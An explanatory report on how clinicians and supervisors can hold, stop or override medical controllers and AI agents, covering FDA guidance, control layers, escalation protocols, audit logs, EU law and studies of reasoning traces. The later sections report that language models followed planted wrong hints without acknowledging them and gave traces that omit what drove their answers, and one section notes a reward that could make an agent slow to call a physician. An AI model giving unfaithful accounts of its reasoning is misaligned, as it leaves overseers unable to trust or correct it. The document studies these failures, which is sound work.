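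The FDA's example of a fallback mode is a drug controller whose sensor becomes disconnected. The controller alerts the user and continues to give the drug at a predetermined rate, without feedback. For norepinephrine this is far better than stopping the pump, but a fixed rate suits the patient only while their condition stays about the same. If they are bleeding, somebody may have to change the rate within minutes. The FDA therefore recommends that the fallback mode not hinder the user from taking over. It also asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they have access to the controls they need, and what training they have had.

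A fallback mode would probably not help the anaesthetist with the false reading, because the sensor is connected and the controller is working as designed. She has to end automatic control herself. The designer must separately decide what the pump does then, based on the treatment. A fluid pump can probably stop, but a norepinephrine pump should usually keep its last rate until she sets a new one.

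The FDA also suggests limits on what the controller can deliver, including maximum and minimum rates, a limit on how fast the rate can change, and a cap on the total dose that counts any drug the body has not yet responded to. For example, a device that mixes oxygen with an anaesthetic gas should never give less than 21% oxygen, roughly the level in air. These limits work even when nobody is watching. In the pause condition, they reduce H, the harm from a wrong action that runs.

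### What the clinician needs to see

A clinician who takes over from a controller needs to know what it has been doing. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the screen should show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. An anaesthetist returning from another task needs this recent history. Some devices also switch between control algorithms, for instance one to start anaesthesia and another to maintain it. The user should be able to see which one is running and when it changes.

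A controller that works well can also hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays at its target for an hour while the controller triples the norepinephrine rate to keep it there. Without the controller, falling pressure would have set off an alarm, or a nurse would have noticed having to keep turning up the drug. The FDA therefore recommends showing the current and past amounts of treatment, with alarms if necessary. The device should also warn the user when it nears its limits, such as when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

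Any alert meant to control a risk counts as an alarm, and the FDA recommends that manufacturers evaluate it as part of the alarm system under another standard, IEC 60601-1-8. This discourages designers from relying on a small message in the corner of a screen. But more warnings mean more interruptions, and the guidance sets no limit on how many warnings one clinician should have to handle.

The FDA also suggests that the log record changes of mode, user inputs, the number of times clinicians intervene, and anything else investigators would need after a failure. It does not specifically ask for the clinician's reason for intervening, so a log could show that an anaesthetist stopped a bolus but not that she did so because she had seen an irregular heartbeat.

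### Testing whether people can intervene

If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA says the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The FDA does not accept a warning in the manual as proof that users can rescue the patient. If a fallback mode needs a response from the user, the manufacturer should also verify that users can carry it out.

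Researchers could test this by connecting the real device to a computer model of a patient. For instance, they could disconnect the sensor of a norepinephrine controller and measure how long an anaesthetist takes to set a safe rate by hand. Because the simulated patient responds to the real pump, they could also see how a slow or wrong reaction affects the patient.

The guidance sets no pass mark or time limit for such tests, so the results are hard to judge. If 18 of 20 anaesthetists respond in time, for example, the failure rate in the test is 10%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. People may also be more alert than usual when they know they are being tested. The FDA says some errors with automation may appear only in real use, so it recommends considering tests in a clinical setting. It also recommends that clinical studies record how users respond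 to faults.

A clinician who rarely adjusts a drug by hand may get worse at it, which the FDA calls skill degradation, but will still have to do it at short notice when the controller fails. The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience automation failures, and their own complacency, in practice sessions. This seems more useful than telling them to stay vigilant.

The FDA did not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The guidance recommends that manufacturers discuss the design and testing of machine-learning controllers with the agency beforehand, and that they describe the model, its training data and how well the data represent the intended patients. That information would help a reviewer assess the controller, but not necessarily help an anaesthetist predict the next dose. A controller that follows a table of clinical rules is easier to check,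 because the clinician can look up what it should do.

In February 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as final. That month, a revised quality regulation for device manufacturers based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect. The guidance predates the revised regulation, but the FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

### Changing the dose without a restart

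A fully automatic controller may have a separate mode for manual dosing. To change the dose, the clinician stops automatic control, gives the treatment by hand and later restarts the controller. A hybrid controller would let the clinician change the dose while it keeps running. In an emergency, this saves the time needed for a restart, and clinicians may be more willing to correct a machine if it takes only one step.

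When a controller restarts, it can also lack a record of treatment given by hand. Suppose an anaesthetist authorises 500 mL of fluid and the controller gives 200 mL. She then switches it to standby, gives 300 mL by hand and restarts it. If the controller counts only its own boluses, it may give another 300 mL, bringing the total to 800 mL. The FDA recommends that, before resuming automatic control, a device prompt the user to enter the treatment they gave. A hybrid could skip this step if the manual dose went through its own pump, although it would still miss fluid from a separate bag.

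A weakness of hybrids is that the controller may undo a correction. Suppose a blood pressure sensor is mounted too high, so it reads too low, and the controller keeps raising the norepinephrine rate. The anaesthetist turns the rate down, but the controller still receives a low reading and turns the rate up again at its next update. She would have to repeat the correction after every update, or notice that it had not lasted.

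The better design therefore depends on why the anaesthetist disagrees with the controller. If she trusts the reading but knows that the surgeon is about to release a clamp, a quick adjustment while the controller keeps running is probably enough. If she thinks the reading is false, she needs the controller to stop acting on it. A hybrid could handle both cases by letting her fix the rate for a set time or until she cancels the setting, provided the screen clearly shows that automatic control is off.

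### Stopping one controller while another keeps running

Several controllers may treat the same patient, and each one affects the others. Propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious, also widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. Giving fluid raises the pressure but dilutes the propofol.

Jafari Ozoumchelooei (2026), in *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices*, simulated this combination. One controller gave fluid to reach a target blood pressure, and the other gave propofol to reach a target depth of anaesthesia. Each had a fast and a slow version, designed independently of the other controller. The table shows how often virtual patients crossed a safety limit on the way to the two targets. The last column also includes limits on blood flow and blood vessel resistance.

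| Fluid controller | Propofol controller | Pressure too low | Anaesthesia too light | Any limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2% | 0% | 18% |
| Fast | Slow | 0% | 23% | 40% |
| Slow | Fast | 59% | 0% | 66% |
| Slow | Slow | 19% | 0% | 34% |

The mismatched pairs did worst. The controllers also worked against each other, raising median fluid use by at least 20% and median propofol use by at least 75% compared with either treatment alone. Some violations were unavoidable, since both targets could have been held safely in only 86% of cases, even after everything had settled.

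Jafari Ozoumchelooei did not test what happens if a clinician stops only one controller, but the results suggest what could go wrong, because a stopped controller resembles a very slow one. If the anaesthetist stops the fluid because of a false reading and a fast propofol controller keeps running, blood pressure may fall with nothing to correct it. If the anaesthetist stops the propofol instead and the fluid keeps running, the fluid may dilute the propofol until the patient starts to wake up. The simulation has not been validated in patients, and its controllers were built for safety analysis, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real device. A real anaesthetist would probably also give some fluid by hand.

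The patient still needs anaesthesia, so stopping everything is not a solution. It would be more useful if stopping one controller brought up a list of the others acting on the patient, with the option to hold their rates constant. The FDA recommends that manufacturers study how control loops interact if clinicians may use them together, and include other closed-loop devices in the risk analysis. This is feasible for a company that makes both pumps, but much harder when a hospital uses two companies' products on the same patient, since it is possible that neither company has tested that pair.

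### Five modes of human authority

Standards for individual devices do not specify how much authority a person should have over a more general agent, such as a robot that plans its own tasks. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a separate software layer between the agent and the robot's motors. The agent can only request actions. The layer allows, modifies or refuses each request, or passes it to a person, and then monitors any action that results. The design has five authority modes, which the table applies to the fluid controller.

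| Mode | What the anaesthetist could do | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Approve or refuse every bolus | No fluid |
| Approval on escalation | Decide only on boluses that the system flags as high-risk | Ordinary boluses run; flagged ones wait |
| Interrupt | Pause or stop a bolus at any time | The bolus runs |
| Takeover | Take direct control and give fluid by hand | The controller continues |
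| Review only | Inspect the record afterwards | The controller continues |

The modes correspond closely to holds, stops and takeovers, except for "review only", which is not an override because it comes too late to change the action. One device could reasonably combine several modes. For example, an anaesthetist might want to approve the first few boluses and be able to interrupt or take over throughout.

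Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. It stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions before they began. In a separate test, it blocked every high-risk action that lacked the required human approval. When the researchers removed the approval step, all of them went ahead. The approvals were random signals, so the test shows that the approval step works, but not that people would make good decisions when asked to approve an action.

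Problems that arose after an action had started were harder to catch. The layer detected about 61% of them overall, but only 25% of cases in which a person came too close to the robot, mainly because the system ignored people nearby unless it was configured for a space shared with humans. Making the monitor as sensitive as possible raised overall detection to 96%, though Qin and colleagues expect higher sensitivity to cause more false alarms. Escalation during an action therefore looks less dependable than approval beforehand, because the system may never alert the clinician to a problem.

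The checks took less than a millionth of a second, and Qin and colleagues expect communication on a real robot to add less than a thousandth of a second. In urgent care, almost all the delay would come from waiting for a person.

If the layer fails, the design halts all actions by default. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause failures in time-critical work. Halting would suit a robot fetching supplies, but a ventilator or a norepinephrine pump would need a fallback mode that keeps working without the layer.

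## Protocol designs: holding an action, recording the reasons and notifying a supervisor

Device standards do not specify who must respond when an agent's action is disputed, how long that person has to respond, or what must be recorded. Two designs published in 2026 specify these details for software agents. One pauses a diagnostic program when a patient looks dangerously ill. The other is a general protocol for any agent that needs a human decision, and it is much less suited to emergencies.

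### DxDirector: stop planning and hand over

DxDirector-7B is a language model that runs a diagnosis from the patient's first vague complaint to the final answer. At each step it poses a question, answers those that need only medical knowledge, and asks a physician to carry out examinations and tests. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DxDirector*, add a safety system that works alongside it:

1. The designers compile a set of high-risk rules from hospital policies, which medical specialists review. The rules cover such things as shock, stroke symptoms, suicidal plans and any step beyond the agent's remit, such as starting a prescription.
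2. A second AI model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's reasoning and the results that physicians enter. A ranking program picks out the ten rules that best match the case.
3. After each step, this supervising model rates the situation green or red.
4. On red, DxDirector stops planning and control passes to a physician. The supervising model selects the minimum context that the physician needs and leaves out speculation.
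5. The system keeps an audit trail. DxDirector's own record lists each step and shows whether the model or a physician supplied it.

Suppose a patient complains of weakness, and a physician enters a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L and an abnormal heart tracing. Potassium that high can stop the heart, so the rating should turn red. The physician should then see those two results rather than a page of possible diagnoses.

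Pausing does little harm here because DxDirector gives no treatment. The physician can treat the potassium while the program waits.

The separate supervisor is a sensible precaution, given how Xu and colleagues trained the agent. The reward for a correct diagnosis was 10 divided by the number of times the agent asked a physician for help, which came to 5 after two requests and 2 after five. The requests were for examinations and tests, not for rescue, but this training could still make a model slow to involve a physician. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) instead proposes that the clinical model assess its own uncertainty and escalate when it finds a problem. This might catch cases that no rule anticipates, but it would miss those where the model is confident and wrong. The design is still conceptual and has not been validated empirically.

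DxDirector's supervisor can fail too. It may miss an emergency if none of its ten rules covers it, or if nobody has entered the patient's blood pressure. The main results in *DxDirector* concern diagnostic accuracy and physicians' workload, not how often the supervisor misses an emergency or raises a false alarm. The agent needs a backstop because, although it outperformed the other models on 1,500 real-world cases, it was right in only 63% of them.

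Xu and colleagues tested whether the step-by-step record helps trace mistakes. They used one AI model to insert errors into correctly diagnosed cases, and another to judge whether the physician, the diagnostic model or both were at fault. With the other models' less structured records, the judging model found about 80% of the physicians' errors but only about half of the models' errors. With DxDirector's records, the two detection rates were closer. This supports labelling each step with who supplied it, although inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

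### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies the hold, the notification and the record in much more detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard. The IETF's page for the June version listed it as an individual's draft, with no group in charge of publishing it.

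Sato's version of 19 May expired on 19 November 2026. The current one, version 07, dates from 5 September and expires on 5 March 2027. The text is still unsettled. Version 05 left out the rules on timeouts, and Sato restored them in version 06. Sato works for a Japanese company with a hotel booking system, and the chain of contacts draws on experience with travellers who could not be reached, which is an unusual origin for a design that might govern medical agents.

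A separate control layer enforces the rules, as in Qin and colleagues' design for robots, so the agent cannot opt out. The layer starts a hold when, for example, a written policy calls for human judgement, the agent declares that it is unsure, or a monitored value crosses a threshold. The ten standard triggers do not include a person's objection, so an anaesthetist who spots an irregular heartbeat could start a hold only if the hospital had added a trigger for objections, which the protocol permits.

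Sato puts diagnosis, treatment planning and prescription in a category where a person must approve every action beforehand, and hospitals cannot switch this requirement off. Each request must go to the most senior chain of contacts. In Sato's example, before an agent starts a patient's next chemotherapy cycle, the oncologist checks the laboratory results and approves the cycle within a set time window. This suits chemotherapy, where an hour's delay rarely matters. A fluid controller would probably fall into the same category, and then every 100 mL bolus would need a senior doctor's approval and a written reason.

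While a decision is pending, the control layer blocks every action that would change anything, whatever the agent's permissions. The agent may still read data and make plans. The ban covers the agent's whole session, so a dispute about one bolus would also stop the same agent from adjusting another drug. If a norepinephrine pump keeps running at its last rate, the ban works like a basic fallback mode, but if the pump needs a new command for each dose, the patient stops receiving the drug.

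The May version had five human decisions, and the current one has six. The table applies them to the fluid controller.

| Decision | What it would mean for the bolus | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Give the 100 mL | Needs a written reason in medicine |
| Approve with constraints | Give it within limits, such as a maximum of 50 mL | Needs a written reason in medicine |
| Redirect | Do something else, such as repeat the measurement | Written policy must allow the new action |
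| Terminate | End the agent's session and cancel its authorisation | Needs a written safety reason |
| Defer | Allow more time to decide | Once per person, for no longer than the original wait |
| Approve with payment | Unavailable; it buys more computing resources | Not valid for medical reviews |

The list does not include a simple refusal. Sato allows refusal only in response to two kinds of request that an agent's action can trigger before it runs, and has not yet settled whether refusal should be a separate decision. In other cases, an anaesthetist who wanted to refuse one bolus but keep the controller running would have to redirect it to something harmless.

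Even after a person approves an action, the control layer checks it against written policy, and the policy prevails if the two conflict. This protects against careless approvals, but it works like a hard stop when the policy is wrong for the patient. A hospital would need to write its emergency exceptions into the policy beforehand.

The chain of contacts is an ordered list of people. Each has a set time to answer, and if one doesn't, the control layer must notify the next within 30 seconds. If a message can't be delivered, the control layer moves to the next person immediately. Only people on the list can decide, which excludes a nurse at the bedside who is not on it.

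**The timeout default** has to be chosen in advance. When one person doesn't answer, the system can try the next, suspend the work, end the session or approve the action automatically. Sato bans automatic approval for high-value actions and for any hold triggered by a written policy. If nobody on the list answers, the system can only suspend the work or end the session. By default, it suspends the work until somebody resolves the suspension manually.

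The record includes every notification, whether it arrived, and each decision. The person deciding signs each decision digitally, which shows who made it and makes any later change detectable. The control layer also signs the request, because the person's signature alone does not show an investigator which action they approved. The written reasons go into a separate store, where nobody can change them.

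### What the waiting times mean in an emergency

Sato's protocol rejects any setting that gives a contact less than 60 seconds to answer. Contacts can answer sooner, so an anaesthetist who responds in five seconds causes only a five-second delay. If three people in turn fail to answer, the delay is at least three minutes, or four if each of the two handovers takes the full 30 seconds.

In cardiac arrest, a delay of even a few minutes lowers the chance of survival. In a 1993 model of cardiac arrests outside hospital, Larsen and colleagues estimated that 67% of patients would survive if all treatment began at the moment of collapse, and that survival fell by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without any treatment. On that estimate, a three-minute wait lowers survival to about 50%, and a four-minute wait to 45%. The American Heart Association has quoted a steeper fall of 7% to 10% a minute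 without chest compressions, and a fall of 3% to 4% with them.

These figures are an extreme case, because nobody would route a defibrillator's shock through this protocol. A four-minute wait is less alarming for the disputed bolus, but it is still long compared with the six minutes the bolus takes to deliver. If everyone is busy, the wait achieves nothing, because the system then suspends the bolus. In the earlier worked example, an unanswered bolus should have gone ahead unless its chance of being wrong was above about 32%. Sato's rules don't allow an unanswered treatment to go ahead if policy has sent it for review.

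Another problem with the timing is that a hold can get longer, but not shorter, when a patient gets worse. If a second warning arrives during the hold, the control layer adds it to the request, resends the request and may extend the wait by a preset amount.

A rule against tired or careless approval could also block a clinician's approvals during an operation. Before accepting an approval, the control layer calculates a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1, based on how fast the person decides, how much their decisions vary, how often they give reasons, how long they have been working and whether they show signs of distress. Suppose that late in a long operation, an anaesthetist has approved ten boluses in a row, taking about three seconds and giving a ready-made reason each time. With the default weights, she gets no credit for speed, variety or working time, 0.20 for giving reasons and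 0.15 for showing no distress. Her total of 0.35 is below the limit of 0.40, so the system blocks her approvals for 30 minutes. A hospital could shorten the block, but not to less than ten minutes.

This may well be automation bias, but she may also be an expert making an easy decision while watching the patient closely, and nobody can tell which from the score. In an operating theatre, it would be safer to show her the waveform and alert a colleague, without taking away her authority.

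Most of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The system could notify all three people at once and accept the first answer. Hospitals could set shorter limits for urgent treatments. They could also add a default, which Sato leaves out, for when nobody answers in time. The device would enter a fallback mode, such as the last safe infusion rate, and sound an alarm at the bedside.

### Stop first, explain afterwards

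Sato's control layer rejects an order to terminate if it comes without a written safety reason. A hold makes this less dangerous because the agent can't start anything new while the person types, but actions already under way continue. If a bolus has started, 20 seconds of typing lets in about another 6 mL, which is harmless for most adults. Twenty seconds of norepinephrine at too high a rate is more serious, and a surgical instrument cutting in the wrong place could do irreversible damage in one second.

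Terminating stops the current action, but it also cancels the agent's authorisation and can end the wider task, so there is a case for asking for an explanation first. Having to give a reason might make people think twice, and a reason written an hour later may reflect how the patient fared more than what the clinician saw. However, the software checks only that the field is not empty, so a clinician in a hurry can type "unsafe", which delays the stop and tells an investigator little.

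It would be better to separate stopping the agent from recording the reason. Pressing stop would halt the agent at once and record the time, the person's identity and the sensor values. The clinician could then choose a reason from a short list or speak it aloud, and add detail before restarting the agent or at the end of the case. If the clinician gave no reason, the system would send reminders, but the stop would remain in effect. Because stored reasons can't be changed, a later explanation should be a new entry with its own timestamp, so that readers can see how long after the event it was written.

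Cancelling the agent's authorisation could remain a separate order that requires a reason beforehand. A physical stop control should also work for anyone within reach, including people not on the contact list. On a ventilator or a norepinephrine pump, this control would start the fallback mode.

### A sample log for the disputed bolus

The log below is for the bleeding patient with the irregular heartbeat. All its values are invented. In this example, the hold lasts one minute and a second doctor gives a fresh judgement.

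| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Sensor values | Mean blood pressure 61 mmHg; heart rate 112; variation in blood pumped per beat 19%; 300 mL given of 500 mL authorised |
| 14:02:01 | Proposal | Give 100 mL over six minutes |
| 14:02:01 | Stated reason | Variation is above the 13% limit, so fluid should increase the blood pumped |
| 14:02:09 | Objection | Dr A, anaesthetist: "Reading unreliable: irregular rhythm" |
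| 14:02:09 | Hold | Bolus suspended; if no decision by 14:03:09, withhold it and sound an alarm |
| 14:02:10 | Notification | Sent to Dr B, supervising consultant; delivered 14:02:12; opened 14:02:31 |
| 14:02:48 | Decision | Dr B: refuse bolus, put controller on standby, check the heart with ultrasound |
| 14:06:30 | Follow-up | Ultrasound shows a well-filled heart; Dr A starts norepinephrine |
| 14:12:00 | Outcome | Mean blood pressure 68 mmHg; total fluid still 300 mL |

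Dr A has to make only one entry during the dispute, and she could do it by tapping a button. The devices can fill in most of the rest. A log that relies on typing will have gaps when the patient is sickest.

The notification has three times because each gives different information. If Dr B had never opened the message, the delivery time would show whether the problem was the network or Dr B. The clocks on the monitor, the pump and the messaging system need to show the same time, since a ten-second difference could make it look as if Dr A objected before the controller proposed anything.

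A reviewer would also want the pressure wave and heart tracing from the minutes before the objection, because the tracing can show whether the rhythm was irregular and the 19% figure can't. If the controller follows fixed rules, the reviewer can easily check its stated reason by running the same inputs through the same version of the software, but an AI model's reasoning trace is harder to check.

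### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

If Dr A had missed the irregular rhythm, there would have been no dispute to record. A log that begins when somebody objects is therefore little use for studying errors that nobody noticed.

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. After an accident, investigators could reconstruct events without relying on witnesses' memories or the manufacturer's account. Winfield and Jirotka thought the investigation mattered as much as the device. Flight recorders have made flying safer because independent investigators read them and publish their findings.

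For the fluid controller, this would mean recording the readings and the decision for every bolus, including those that nobody questioned. Investigators could then search for other boluses given during an irregular rhythm and estimate how often anaesthetists missed the problem. The recorder would not help the patient during the operation, because it doesn't pause anything or alert anyone.

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard that Winfield helped to lead and that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It sets out what different groups should be able to find out about an autonomous system, with separate levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires little more than clear documentation, while a higher one requires that they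 can ask the system why it has just done something. For investigators, the higher levels require fuller recordings of what the system did and why.

The groups need different information about the same bolus. Dr A needs a few words on a screen within seconds, whereas an investigator can spend a week on the full recording. A device might therefore score well for one and badly for the other. Hospitals can use IEEE 7001 to specify the level of transparency they want when they buy a device, and to check what they have received. The standard is voluntary and doesn't set one level for every machine.

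### A robot that shortens its own deadline

Escalation can also depend on a timer that starts when the system detects an event. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a four-legged companion robot for older people living alone. If the system detects a possible emergency, the robot stops moving, turns its light yellow and asks, "Are you okay?" The person can say "okay" or press a button to end the check, or ask for help to trigger the alarm at once. If the person doesn't answer in time, the robot sounds an alarm and the system alerts other devices, with optional emails and texts to chosen contacts.

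The waiting time depends on a risk score. A sudden fall adds 0.55, lying down for several seconds 0.35, closed eyes 0.25, and a phrase such as "I feel dizzy" 0.50, up to a maximum of 1. The system waits 60 seconds at the lowest level that starts a check, 40 seconds once the score reaches 0.70, and 20 seconds once it reaches 0.90. When new signs appear, it calculates a new deadline from that moment and keeps whichever deadline is earlier.

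In the staged tests, for example, a fall alone led to the alarm after 60 seconds. When the system detected the person lying down about 7 seconds after the fall, the score rose to 0.90 and the system allowed another 20 seconds, so the alarm came about 27 seconds after the fall. The system never postpones the deadline. A fall stops counting towards the score after 30 seconds, but the system still raises the alarm at 60 because a fading signal doesn't mean the person has recovered.

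The stop command halts the robot's movement immediately in any mode but doesn't cancel the alerts, so somebody can stop a robot that is in the way without cancelling the call for help. Ending the emergency mode takes two reset commands within ten seconds, which guards against an accidental reset. A hospital pump could separate the two functions in the same way, with one control to stop the infusion and another to close the alert.

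The system followed the rules in all 105 automated trials and in 25 physical trials, but one researcher acted out every fall and no older adults took part. Meng and colleagues tested the help, okay, stop and reset commands only in demonstrations, not in the logged trials, and did not measure how long the alerts took to reach anyone. Sleep is a likely problem, because a person dozing in a chair may not hear the question and the alarm will follow a minute later. The log holds the detected signs and their times but no images or sound. This protects privacy in the home, but an investigator could confirm only that the system detected a fall, not whether one had happened.

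The robot treats silence as a sign of danger because the person it is asking may be unconscious. A busy anaesthetist's failure to answer a fluid controller isn't evidence about the patient's condition, so the controller shouldn't copy the robot's timeout default. The shrinking deadline suits the controller better. It could allow 60 seconds for an answer while blood pressure is stable and 20 if the pressure starts to fall quickly, then call a second doctor.

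### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Related articles require manufacturers and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

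The sample log would record the clinician's reason and the time a supervisor opened a message, neither of which Article 12 specifically requires. Sato maps the pending state to Article 14 and the event log to Article 12, but this is the draft's own interpretation and gives a manufacturer no legal assurance.

The duties cover AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. They also cover some listed uses, including AI that triages emergency patients. Manufacturers must build in the logging and the means of control, and hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A fluid controller that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, even though it can give a bolus without human approval.

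Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so manufacturers should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to their product.

The Machinery Regulation covers robots more generally. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A surgical robot comes mainly under the EU's medical device law, which also applies machinery safety requirements where they are more specific than its own. The robot dog, if a company sold it, would probably come under the Machinery Regulation directly.

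The regulation requires a record of the safety software's decisions, kept for a year, for machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve. Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and safety software updates, kept for five years. Both records exist mainly so that authorities can check whether the machine complies, a narrower purpose than Winfield and Jirotka had in mind. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that works at all times and halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Neither law makes a stop conditional on a written reason, so both are compatible with a design in which the machine stops first and the explanation is requested later.

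## Tests of reasoning records, override reasons and supervisor alerts

The records and alerts that a protocol requires do little good if the recorded reasons are wrong or nobody acts on the alert. Researchers have tested the machine's reasons, the clinician's reasons and the alerts separately. Most of these tests used exam questions, drug warnings or laboratory results, so they are only indirect evidence about a disputed bolus.

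### Does a reasoning trace show what drove the answer?

An AI model's reasoning trace can be medically sound and still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recommends fluid and its trace cites low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, but the recommendation actually depended on a line in the notes where an earlier doctor had written "probably dehydrated". A reviewer reading the trace would think the model had based its recommendation on the measurements. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to mark such reasoning, points out that marking a trace for completeness and correctness can't reveal this problem. Researchers have to change something, run the model again and compare the results.

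Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one test they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, which could have alerted a reviewer, but Claude chose the wrong answer about as often as the others.

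Developers train these models to follow instructions, so an explicit hint may have more influence than a stray remark in a patient's notes. However, Afolabi and colleagues also describe a similar result from MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that used seven kinds of hint. It scored models on accuracy, on resisting misleading hints and on acknowledging them, and no model combined good performance with safety.

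In another test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that many steps were justifications added afterwards.

This is weaker evidence than the hint test. If a patient has a fever, a stiff neck and a rash, any two of these might lead to the same diagnosis, so a finding can matter without being indispensable. Removing one step at a time therefore gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, as the paper states. The paper also reports that blanking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. But each model initially got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, so the correction rate is based on very few questions, and overall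 accuracy fell slightly.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026; a different Xu from DxDirector's) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They altered medical questions in ways that would matter to a clinician, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", "mild" to "severe", or a child's age to an old person's. They then checked whether the trace mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for the 11 models whose traces they could read.

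| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The change should still have appeared in the trace. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, the researchers changed the condition to the chronic form, but the model's trace was still about the acute form.

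The 16.6% is more worrying for anyone investigating an error, because in those cases the trace did not mention the fact that changed the answer. The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases in which an alteration had changed the answer, and both judged the new answer harmful in ten. In one of those ten, changing the patient's age or sex turned a case that looked like sepsis into a non-urgent one.

A model might take in a new fact without repeating it, which would make the traces look worse than they are. Xu and colleagues therefore had another AI model judge the traces by meaning instead of by matching words, and the 72.9% became 74.3%. They also cut or altered the traces and let the models continue. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models still had the original question and could work out the answer again from it, so this shows that they didn't need the trace,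 but they may still use one in some cases.

Most of the 14 models are small, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. The questions were also multiple-choice, and models may rely more on written steps when questions are harder. Training models to reason at length did not solve the problem. One such model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had no mention and no change in only 51% of cases, but mainly because its answer changed without explanation more often. Reviewers also can't count on newer models to leave a fuller record, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

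### What a reviewer can rely on

The most reliable parts of the log are the inputs the machine received, the actions it took and the times of each, because none of these depends on the model's explanation of its own behavior. They can still mislead, since a log may accurately record a false reading.

A reviewer should treat the model's stated reason as a hypothesis. If the hospital has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, the reviewer can remove the fact cited in the trace, run the model several times and see whether the recommendation changes. This takes too long to help during an operation but is feasible for an inquiry.

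Xu and colleagues call the traces they studied decorative, meaning only that the text did not drive the answer. Such a trace could still help a clinician spot a mistake, for instance if it describes the heart rhythm as regular while the monitor shows an irregular one.

A computer that supervises an agent by reading its trace has the same difficulty as a human reviewer. DxDirector's supervising model has less of this difficulty because it also receives the results physicians enter, so it can respond to a dangerous result that the agent's reasoning omits.

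### What clinicians enter when they override a warning

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list the main motives hospitals have for asking clinicians why they dismissed a drug warning. Asking may show that the prescriber knew about the danger, inform the pharmacist, make the prescriber think again, or help the hospital improve its warnings. The evidence is discouraging for most of these purposes.

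Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested whether an alert would make prescribers reconsider combining warfarin, which slows blood clotting, with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which add to the risk of bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. One was an ordinary commercial alert that needed no response. The other made prescribers pause and enter a specific reason to override it, according to the trial's registration on MedPath, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

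Requiring a response did not detectably reduce inappropriate orders. Clinicians refrained from reordering the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of the ordinary ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This rules out a dramatic improvement, but the new alert may have improved prescribing moderately or made it worse. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, and some patients may have had good reason to take both drugs.

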